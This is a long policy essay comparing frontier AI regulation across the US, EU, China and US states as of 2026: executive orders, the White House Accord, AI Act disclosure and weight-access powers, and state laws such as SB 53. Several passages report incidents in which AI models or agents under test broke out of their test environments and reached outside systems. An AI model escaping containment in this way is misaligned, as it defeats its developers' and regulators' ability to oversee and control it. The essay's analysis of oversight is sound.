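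Trump did not cancel the voluntary commitments of July 2023, and according to Wang and colleagues they remained in place after the order ended. The agreements that gave NIST's testers access to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, before and after release, were also voluntary. They did not cover every frontier developer, and the Congressional Research Service notes that they did not provide for public access to the results.

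### Executive Order 14409

Trump returned to the subject after models became much better at finding and exploiting software flaws. In May 2026 Google and Microsoft agreed to give the government access to their models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. That month Trump postponed a ceremony to sign an AI order because he was worried about a similar policy. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that he signed one less than two weeks later, on 2 June. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days of access before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the final version asked for about a month.

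The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the full title of Executive Order 14409, told agencies to set up the following process within 60 days:

1. Officials develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks and cyber defence.
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides.
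3. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which could include operators of power grids or hospitals that want to find flaws in their own systems.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer. Participation is voluntary, and under Section 3(c) nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, "preclearance" or permit for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing a model. Altman had called for such a licence in 2023. The clause covers publishing weights as well as selling access, so officials cannot use this process to require developers to get permission before posting a model online.

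| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Mandatory for covered developers | Voluntary |
| Models covered | Above a computing threshold, until Commerce set other conditions | Those with advanced cyber abilities, as the NSA's director decides |
| What the government gets | Reports on training, weights and safety tests | Access to the model |
| Weights | Reports on ownership, possession and protection | No specific provision |
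| Dangers covered | Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control | Mainly cyberattacks |

Trump's order gives officials access to test models, which Biden's did not, and testing can reveal abilities that a developer missed or left out of a report. But the order does not define "access", so government testers could use an API, work on the developer's premises or receive a copy of the weights. The order requires protections for confidentiality, intellectual property and cybersecurity, and against disloyal insiders, which would matter most if the government held a copy. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers.

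Choosing models by ability also covers small models that are unusually good at hacking, which the computing threshold misses. But developers are less certain whether their models are covered, because they cannot run a classified test themselves.

The Congressional Research Service points out other gaps. A major developer could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, and 30 days might be too short to find the dangers. The order also provided no new money for the work. Federal officials later left open-weight models out of the testing, which became part of the dispute over Kimi K3.

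Mondaq's legal commentary *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* argues that participation in the order's voluntary framework could become close to mandatory in practice, since a company that refuses risks its reputation and closer attention from national security officials. The administration had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. In December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, described a bill to license advanced models as in effect formalising what the administration was already doing.

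If they are right, developers have some of the burdens of licensing without its safeguards. A licensing law would normally state which models need approval, what a developer must prove and how it can appeal. Under informal pressure, a company must guess what officials will accept, and outsiders cannot tell whether the government treats competitors alike.

The rules of the voluntary process were also hard to examine. On 9 September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework officials had drawn up under the order. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access. A published test of hacking ability could guide attackers, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. These are good reasons to keep the tests secret, but they do not apply to rules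 about who may take part, how long a review lasts and what happens to the results.

Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw the order as a turn away from the relative freedom the administration had first given developers. This narrow change brought federal testers closer to the most capable models but did not restore the duty to report who held the weights and how they were protected.

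### The White House Accord of September 2026

The next step was another set of promises. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models under test reached systems outside their test environments. On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name that Trump prefers for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control:

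1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. It watches for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure that models do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
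4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026) described it more plainly as self-regulation in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The accord's text leaves room for later laws, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks was more satisfied and said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

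The outside auditor is an improvement on 2023, when companies promised outside testing of their models but nobody was assigned to check the companies' own controls. The accord is also more precise on timing than the earlier commitments, because it now has dates. After a meeting at the White House on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will also "aim" to have the board committee review their compliance by the January date.

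The accord does less well on the other points Wang and colleagues raised. The companies will write the standards themselves, and Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* reports that they will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. One company's auditor might fine-tune a model and inspect its internal values, while another's might only send it questions, and both companies could claim to have met the third requirement.

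Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who wants mandatory government reviews, said in November that outside testing organisations lacked the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His point is strongest for cyber and biological weapons, where some of the relevant knowledge is classified. A private auditor can still check whether a company's monitoring works or whether staff ignored a warning.

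The accord has no separate layer for weight security, although a model escaping its test environment may exploit the same weaknesses as a thief breaking into it. The four layers also include little about disclosure outside the company. Under the accord, an auditor who finds a serious fault reports it to the board committee, and the company decides whether to tell the government or the public.

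## The European Union's AI Act

Under the White House Accord, each company decides what outsiders learn. Most of its signatories also offer their models in the European Union, where the law entitles officials, business customers and the public to different kinds of information. The EU adopted the AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in June 2024. The Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. It allows officials to demand access to the model's weights in some circumstances, but does not require anyone to publish them.

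### How foundation models became the main dispute

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. The draft regulated AI by use. It banned a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring, and set strict rules for others, such as sorting job applications. A model with thousands of possible uses did not fit this scheme. Senator Hirono later raised the same problem with IBM's proposal in Washington.

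On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament voted by 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, for duties on developers of foundation models. Before releasing a model, a developer would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, check the data for bias, test the model with the help of independent experts, register it in an EU database and write documentation for businesses that build on it. Developers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. These duties would apply to open-source models as well as those sold through an API.

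Parliament then had to agree on a text with the Council, which represents the national governments. During the autumn both sides moved towards light duties for most models and heavier ones for the most powerful. On 10 November France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models of any size, and the talks stalled. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, two start-ups developing their own models, had lobbied against such rules.

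The three governments explained their alternative in an informal paper later that month. They wanted the Act to regulate applications of AI, not the underlying technology. Developers would follow codes of conduct and publish model cards, short documents listing details such as a model's size, intended uses, limits and test results. A European body could help write guidelines and check the cards. Governments would consider introducing penalties only if companies repeatedly broke the codes.

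The governments had reason to worry that detailed rules would soon be outdated and would burden small European challengers most. But their plan would have shifted the burden to other small companies. A business that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model has to show that the tool is accurate and fair, but only the model's developer knows how the model was trained and where it fails. Companies also kept their White House commitments unevenly, which is evidence against relying on codes without penalties.

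Negotiators reached a deal late on 8 December after three days of talks. It set basic disclosure duties for all general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for foundation models, and further duties for those with "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. France, Germany and Italy kept their codes, but the codes' role changed. A company can use an approved code to show that it obeys the law, or it must show this some other way.

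The two sides had disagreed about whether disclosure should be binding. Neither had asked for a general duty to publish weights, so Parliament was not making a concession when the final text left it out.

### Who receives what

The main duties are in Article 53, and two annexes list the details. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, specifies who receives each kind of information.

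| Duty | Main contents | Who receives it | Does the open-source exemption remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex XI) | Architecture, number of parameters, training data and methods, computing, energy use, test results | The Commission's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Yes |
| Information for integration (Annex XII) | Capabilities and limits, architecture, number of parameters, type and origin of training data | Businesses that build the model into their own products | Yes |
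| Copyright policy | How the developer complies with copyright law, including requests not to use a work for training | No set recipient | No |
| Summary of training content | The material used to train the model, on an official template | The public | No |
| Systemic-risk duties (Article 55) | Tests, risk reduction, reports of serious incidents, protection against theft and attack | Mainly the AI Office | The exemption is not available |

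Annex XI covers most of what OpenAI left out of its GPT-4 report. DATUREX's *Annex XI*, a copy of the text, lists the architecture and the number of parameters among the items every developer must record. The copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu adds the amount of computing used, the training time, and how the developer obtained, selected and cleaned the data. Developers must also record the model's energy consumption, or estimate it from the computing used if they don't know the figure. A company could therefore no longer withhold from officials the details that OpenAI refused to give Fortune in 2023, though it could still withhold them from journalists.

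Business customers receive less information about training but more about practical use. The European Commission's *Annex 12* requires the developer to tell them how the model works with other software, which formats it accepts and how much text it can take at once. They are also supposed to be told the architecture and the number of parameters. Article 53 weakens this right by adding that the duty does not override trade secret protection. The Act does not specify what happens when a developer considers the size of its model a trade secret.

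The public gets only the summary of training content. It must be "sufficiently detailed", and the AI Office's template requires the main datasets and the most heavily used websites, but not a list of individual works. A newspaper might find its website in the summary, but a novelist whose book was part of a large collection may not be able to tell that it was used.

*Article 55*, in the copy of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires more than documentation from developers of models with systemic risk. They must attack their own models to find weaknesses, assess and reduce risks to the EU as a whole, and report serious incidents without undue delay. They must also protect the models and the machines that hold them. This security duty resembles the White House commitment on unreleased weights, but a company that neglects it can be fined.

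An official Code of Practice, which independent experts finished in July 2025, explains how to meet all these duties. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Mistral signed it, but Meta did not.

### The exemption for open models

Article 53(2) exempts developers from the first two duties in the table if they publish a model's weights along with information on its architecture and use. The licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model. The developer does not have to publish its training code or data, so a model in the G7's "Open Weights AI" grade could qualify. Llama's licence restricts use, so it probably does not meet the requirement.

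The exemption is partly reasonable, because anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters and test it without the developer's help. A university group that releases a small model may also have nobody to write regulatory files. But much of Annex XI covers information that the weights do not contain, such as the training process, the developer's own tests and the source of the data. DeepSeek and Mistral released the weights of R1 and Mistral 7B while disclosing little of this information. Exempt developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary, but these fill only part of the gap.

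The exemption is a weak incentive to publish model weights. A company that publishes them avoids preparing two sets of documents but gives up control of a model that may have cost millions to build. Companies that sell access to closed models have no reason to change their business for that saving, though it helps developers that already planned to release their weights.

The incentive disappears for models with systemic risk, whose developers must provide full documentation even if they publish everything. The Act does not forbid these developers to release the weights. Its duty to protect a model against theft allows release, since the Code asks signatories to guard the weights only until they publish or delete them. The duty to reduce risk is a greater obstacle, because a developer cannot monitor private copies or count on the safeguards in them to last.

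People who modify an open model do not automatically take on its developer's duties, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Under the Commission's guidelines, they normally take on those duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. The second company in the earlier example of a licensing gap would itself count as a developer, because it added 5 × 10^25 FLOP to an open model trained with 6 × 10^25, or 83% as much.

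### GPT-4 and the two thresholds

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. OpenAI has never published the figure for GPT-4. The research group Epoch AI estimates it at about 2 × 10^25:

2 × 10^25 ÷ 10^25 = 2, or twice the European threshold

2 × 10^25 ÷ 10^26 = 0.2, or a fifth of the American one

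The estimate for GPT-4 is uncertain, and this matters more in Europe because half the estimated figure would put the model exactly at the European threshold, while reaching the American one would take five times the estimate. The same comparison for two open-weight models shows how far apart the thresholds are in practice.

| Model | Training computing (FLOP) | European presumption (10^25) | American reporting rule (10^26) |
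|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 65 billion weights (2023) | 5.5 × 10^23 | Below | Below |
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 2 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion weights (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above | Below |

Suppose OpenAI were bringing out GPT-4 for the first time today. In Europe it would have to:

1. notify the Commission once it knew that the training would cross the threshold
2. record the architecture, size, computing, energy use and data for the authorities
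3. give its business customers the information in Annex XII
4. adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content
5. test the model for systemic risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the weights

The interim rule in Biden's order would have required none of these steps for the same model. Neither set of rules would have made OpenAI release the weights. The real GPT-4 also had longer to comply than this example suggests, because the Act as adopted gave models already on the market until August 2027.

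A developer whose model crosses the threshold can still argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a smaller model whose abilities or number of users cause concern. The lower threshold therefore determines which developers officials should look at first. It also covers more companies each year as computing gets cheaper, including some whose models are well behind the frontier.

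### The Commission's access to models

The Act comes closest to forcing disclosure of weights through two powers that the Commission can use against an individual developer. The European Commission's *Article 91* lets it demand the documentation described above and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is obeying the law. If the answers are not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model. The office can also test a model to investigate systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts.

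For these tests, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*, officials may request access through an API or other "appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Act does not mention weights here. On a narrow reading, source code does not include them, and officials would learn very little about how the model behaves. But "including" makes source code one example, so other means could also qualify.

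In July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* removed most of the doubt. These procedural rules list "access to model weights" separately from access to source code, along with access to the computers that run the model and permission to inspect and change the model's internal state during use. Officials may ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* had reported the same plan for code, weights and computers from the draft.

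A developer could still argue in court that the Commission may not widen the Act through secondary rules. That argument looks difficult to win, because the phrase "technical means and tools" is broad and the tests would often be pointless without the weights. The developer would do better to argue that a particular request goes too far, since the rules require access to suit the purpose of the test and each request to state its reasons, its conditions and a deadline.

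The Commission can require what Casper and colleagues, writing about audits, called white-box access. Its experts could run the tests on the developer's machines without taking a copy of the weights.

Under one of the new rules, the Commission may tell a developer to switch off any logging that would record what visiting testers do, because a company that saw the test questions could train its model to pass them. But security staff rely on the same logs to notice someone copying the weights. The rule applies only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the test require, so the Commission and the developer will have to agree on which logging can safely continue.

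National authorities can see the source code of high-risk AI systems only under specific conditions, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 74*. Google had lobbied against access to source code in 2021. The final Act allows this access as a last resort for high-risk systems and as one of several ordinary tools for testing general-purpose models.

### Confidentiality

Officials must keep the information they obtain confidential. Article 78, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78*, protects trade secrets, expressly including source code. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for their work, and they must store it securely and delete it once they no longer need it. A company that gives its weights to the Commission under these conditions can therefore still claim them as a trade secret.

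The rules for outside experts are similar. Before appointing one, the Commission checks the expert's security and considers whether the expert has had contracts with the developer or any competitor in the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an appointment. These rules largely match the legal safeguards that Casper and colleagues proposed for auditors.

Article 78 restricts what officials may ask for and what they may pass on, but it does not say that a company can refuse a proper request because the answer contains a trade secret. A critique published by Oxford Law Blogs (2025) misses this distinction. It argues that Article 78 favours companies because regulators have to show that they strictly need information, while a company can obstruct them merely by calling it confidential.

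The 2026 procedural rules also address part of the complaint. When the Commission is considering a fine, it can make a company justify its confidentiality claims document by document. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. It may even disclose a genuine business secret if there is an overriding interest, after giving the company a week to object.

The same rules protect developers' secrets from competitors. A company accused of breaking the Act has a right to see the evidence, which might include a competitor's documents. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the unredacted versions, and they may not show them to their client. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from them.

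The critics are right that the public gains little from officials' access to model weights. Officials could examine a model's weights for months, and outside researchers might never learn what they found. The Act allows this secrecy so that companies will cooperate. In the United States, companies have challenged even a requirement to publish information about training data as a taking of trade secrets.

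### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers of new models have had to follow these rules since 2 August 2025. For the first year the Commission could not punish them, so the AI Office relied on informal talks. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, as its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced. The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems that summer but did not change this date.

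The possible fines are large. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage takes over once turnover passes €500 million (15 million ÷ 0.03). For Alphabet, Google's parent company, it would come to more than €9 billion, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

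Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Article 91 obliges developers to supply what the Commission asks for. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two groups of requests. The first went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined the AI Office's informal talks.

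The summary is the only document that every developer has to publish about how it trained a model. A year after the duty began, the dozens of companies in the second group had not produced one, which is a poor sign for the Act's public disclosure rules, although some may have had older models that were not yet covered. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies also received requests, and rightly cautions that a request does not mean the recipient broke the law.

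By then the Commission was also dealing with the AI agents that had broken out of tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told the companies to get their models under control and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" a model (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information. The office had decided that the documents they disclosed voluntarily were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

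It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether it applies to models that escape from a test. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the Act does not apply during testing, but does apply once a model gets out and affects the European market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, which quotes the official, expects companies to contest this reading.

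A company can argue that a model which escapes has not been "placed on the market", because nobody offered it to a customer. The Commission can cite Article 55, which requires developers to deal with systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The Commission's argument is good if the escaped model was a version of one already on sale, but much weaker if it was an experimental model that the company never releases.

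On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, this time about how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that officials lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. A duty to disclose can only produce information that the developer has collected, and ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also records her explanation that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing.

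The weights would not have filled this gap, because although they can help an expert find out what a model can do, they don't record which computers it entered last July. To learn that, officials need logs, internal reports and people who will answer questions. The Commission has so far requested this kind of information. By early December it had not announced a fine or said that it had asked for access to anyone's weights.

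This caution is partly deliberate. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that the Commission prefers informal talks and treats formal powers as a fallback. The caution also reflects a shortage of people, and a right to inspect weights is of little use without people who know how to examine them. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the most powerful models as small, and the supply of independent experts able to test them as smaller still. He cites a recommendation by the group Pour Demain that the AI Office should have at least 160 staff for general-purpose models by 2030.

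The threat of a recall is also limited for open-weight models, because an order to the developer will not remove existing copies. The July rules give the Commission a more useful power over these models, allowing it to block a release before opening formal proceedings. To do so, the Commission must have initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage. This still falls short of licensing, because developers can publish without permission and officials have to notice the danger in time.

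### China's measures of 2023

China required disclosure to regulators before the EU had agreed on its AI Act. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023, and the measures took effect on 15 August. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to research kept within a company or laboratory.

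When officials inspect a service, Article 19 requires its provider to explain the source, size and type of the training data, the rules for labelling the data and how the algorithm works. The provider must also give any technical and data support the inspection needs. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential. Services that could influence public opinion have to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government.

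These explanations overlap with what Annex XI requires, and in both systems the provider gives them to officials who promise to keep them secret. China's measures have a different purpose, which is largely to control what a service tells its users, including about politics. They set no computing threshold above which a model counts as more dangerous. They also do not require a public summary of training data, so a Chinese copyright holder gets less from them than a European one does from the Act.

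The measures do not mention model weights. "Technical support" can be read at least as broadly as the phrase in Article 92, and an inspector might use it to ask for access. But the measures do not require a company to publish its model, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot released weights for their own reasons.

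## American bills and state laws on transparency

In Europe and China, developers make most of their required disclosures to officials. In December 2023, two members of the US Congress introduced a bill that would have made much of the same information public. The bill failed, and the first American laws on frontier models came from the states. Those laws require developers to publish safety plans and test summaries, but let them decide whether to release weights.

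### The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act

Representative Don Beyer of Virginia introduced H.R. 6881 on 22 December 2023 with Anna Eshoo of California, a fellow Democrat. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* (2023) gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, nine months to write the detailed rules. The FTC would decide which information developers had to send to it and which they had to publish. It had to consider including:

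- the sources of the training data, with whatever copyright owners would need to enforce their rights
- the size and make-up of the data, and how the developer filtered and labelled them
- the model's purposes, known limits and risks, and past changes
- test results, and the model's precautions on subjects such as medicine, biological synthesis and elections
- the computing power used to train and run the model

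OpenAI had refused to publish several of these details about GPT-4. The bill only required the FTC to "consider" them, so the agency could have left any of them out. It could also have added other information it thought necessary for transparency. The bill did not mention weights, and the FTC would have found it hard to add them because the bill's findings said that transparency should not compromise developers' intellectual property.

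The bill covered models with more than 30,000 monthly users or 100,000 monthly outputs. These are low numbers. A service with 1,000 users who each ask four questions a day would pass the second threshold:

1,000 × 4 × 30 = 120,000 outputs a month

The definition of a foundation model was much narrower. The model generally had to have at least a billion parameters. It also had to perform well at tasks that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so. A developer could have argued that its popular model was not dangerous enough to qualify, and the FTC would have had to prove otherwise before it could demand the test results.

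The bill would have required the FTC to consider whether different rules should apply to open-source models, but it did not say what those rules might be. It expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

Beyer tried again on 26 March 2026 with H.R. 8094, joined by Mike Lawler, a Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a Democrat. The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sets firmer disclosure requirements for companies than his earlier bill and covers fewer small services.

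| | H.R. 6881 (2023) | H.R. 8094 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those with dangerous abilities and more than 30,000 monthly users or 100,000 monthly outputs | Those with dangerous abilities, or more than 10 million monthly users, or more than 10 million monthly downloads, or more than 10^26 operations in training |
| Listed information | The FTC considers each item | The FTC must include each item |
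| Training data | Sources, filtering, labelling and help for copyright owners | A "sufficiently detailed summary" of sources, a broad description of the data and how the developer manages them |
| Trade secrets | The findings call for protecting intellectual property | Not among the listed grounds for redaction |
| Open-source models | The FTC considers different rules | "Fully open-source" models are exempt |

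The new bill also requires companies to describe how they monitor and respond to harmful incidents. Companies may redact documents to protect security, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal law, and they must briefly justify each redaction. They may not redact documents just to hide their methods from competitors, although the FTC may let them submit "sensitive" information without publishing it. The bill does not specify whether commercially sensitive information qualifies.

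The exemption depends on another undefined term, "fully open-source." If it means that a developer has published its training code and data as well as its weights, very few models qualify, and those few have already disclosed more about their data than the bill would require. If the FTC accepted weights alone, DeepSeek could qualify with a model like R1 while keeping its training code and data private. Legisletter's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), a guide to the bill, predicts debate over the term during the FTC's rulemaking.

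Open-weight models outside the exemption could still fall below the numerical thresholds. gpt-oss-120b has about 3 million downloads a month, less than a third of the number required, and Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model with less than 10^26 operations. The FTC could cover such models anyway by finding that their abilities were dangerous.

H.R. 8094 has made little progress. The House Energy and Commerce Committee has to consider it first, and according to Legisletter, none of the committee's 54 members had cosponsored the bill by June. PolicySoup's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) still listed it in committee in August. Unless it becomes law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, Beyer will have to introduce it again.

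### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California first tried a stronger bill, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, and barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. Their final report, in June 2025, emphasised transparency and reporting. Wiener then rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, to follow the report, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

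Industry groups still objected, and the legislature narrowed SB 53 before passing it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes. The legislature removed independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. It also dropped the requirement that companies publish their assessments of risks from models they use only internally. The AI company Anthropic supported the bill. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and in his signing statement he called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

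California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", whose models take more than 10^26 operations to train. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets out four main kinds of disclosure.

1. **A safety framework.** A large developer publishes its plan for dealing with catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident involving its model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The plan has to cover how the company decides that an ability is dangerous, what precautions it takes and how it uses outside testers. If the company materially changes the plan, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.
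2. **A report at release.** Every frontier developer publishes basic facts such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses. A large developer adds summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and the extent to which outsiders took part.
3. **Regular summaries of internal risk.** Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer tells the state's Office of Emergency Services about any assessment of catastrophic risks from its own use of its models. The public does not see these summaries.
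4. **Incident reports.** A frontier developer reports a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell the appropriate authority.

Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law doesn't require them to send that version to the state.

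A frontier developer below the revenue threshold only has to publish the basic facts, none of them about test results or training. The penalties apply only to large developers.

SB 53 therefore leaves out most of what OpenAI withheld about GPT-4. A separate California law, AB 2013, covers training data, and xAI has challenged it in court. GPT-4's system card came close to what SB 53 requires developers to publish when they release a model, although GPT-4 would have been too small for the law to cover.

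### Where SB 53 mentions weights

A large developer's framework must address, among other subjects, "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". This wording concerns protection, and "unreleased" resembles the wording of the 2023 White House commitment. The company must describe its approach and follow it, but the state does not set a minimum level of security.

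How much this protects the weights depends on how precisely the company writes its framework. If the framework says that only 50 named employees can copy the weights, and the company gives a 51st person permission, it breaks its own framework and can face a penalty. If the framework says that the company limits access "as appropriate", the Attorney General would find it much harder to prove a violation.

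The other main reference to weights is in the definition of a critical safety incident. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft, counts only if it results in death or injury. A company whose weights are stolen therefore has nothing to report under this heading until someone is killed or hurt as a result, when it may be too late for a warning to help. The chapter on whistleblowers uses a wider definition that includes property damage, but this affects which employees the law protects, not what the company must report.

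SB 53 does not require or forbid publishing weights. It defines deploying a model as making it available for others to use, modify or copy, among other things, so a developer that posts the weights of a covered model must publish the usual report. The strongest restriction on release could come from the developer's own framework. If the developer promises there to keep a model with certain abilities private, publishing that model would violate the law.

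The law also only partly deals with companies that build on someone else's open model. In the earlier example, two companies trained a model one after the other, and only their combined computing passed 10^26 operations. California counts both the original training and later modifications towards its threshold, so the finished model seems to be covered. But the law defines a frontier developer by the computing that "the person has used", and the second company could argue that its own share was below the threshold. By January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes needed to these definitions.

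### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, began with stricter terms than California's law. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes a yearly independent audit and a duty to give officials the full, unredacted safety plan. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, but she had already agreed changes with the legislature. She objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to the firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act close to California's law.

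The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), contains neither the audit nor the duty to hand over unredacted plans. Its requirements for safety frameworks and release reports are nearly identical to California's, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls them identical. However, New York requires a description "in detail", which gives officials slightly more reason to reject a vague one.

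New York also added a requirement that large developers file a disclosure statement identifying themselves and their main owners. A developer without a current statement on file may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. This resembles licensing, except that developers do not have to pass a safety test before filing.

Illinois started from the same base but restored the audit requirement. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The text is in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

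| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | Those training models with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same |
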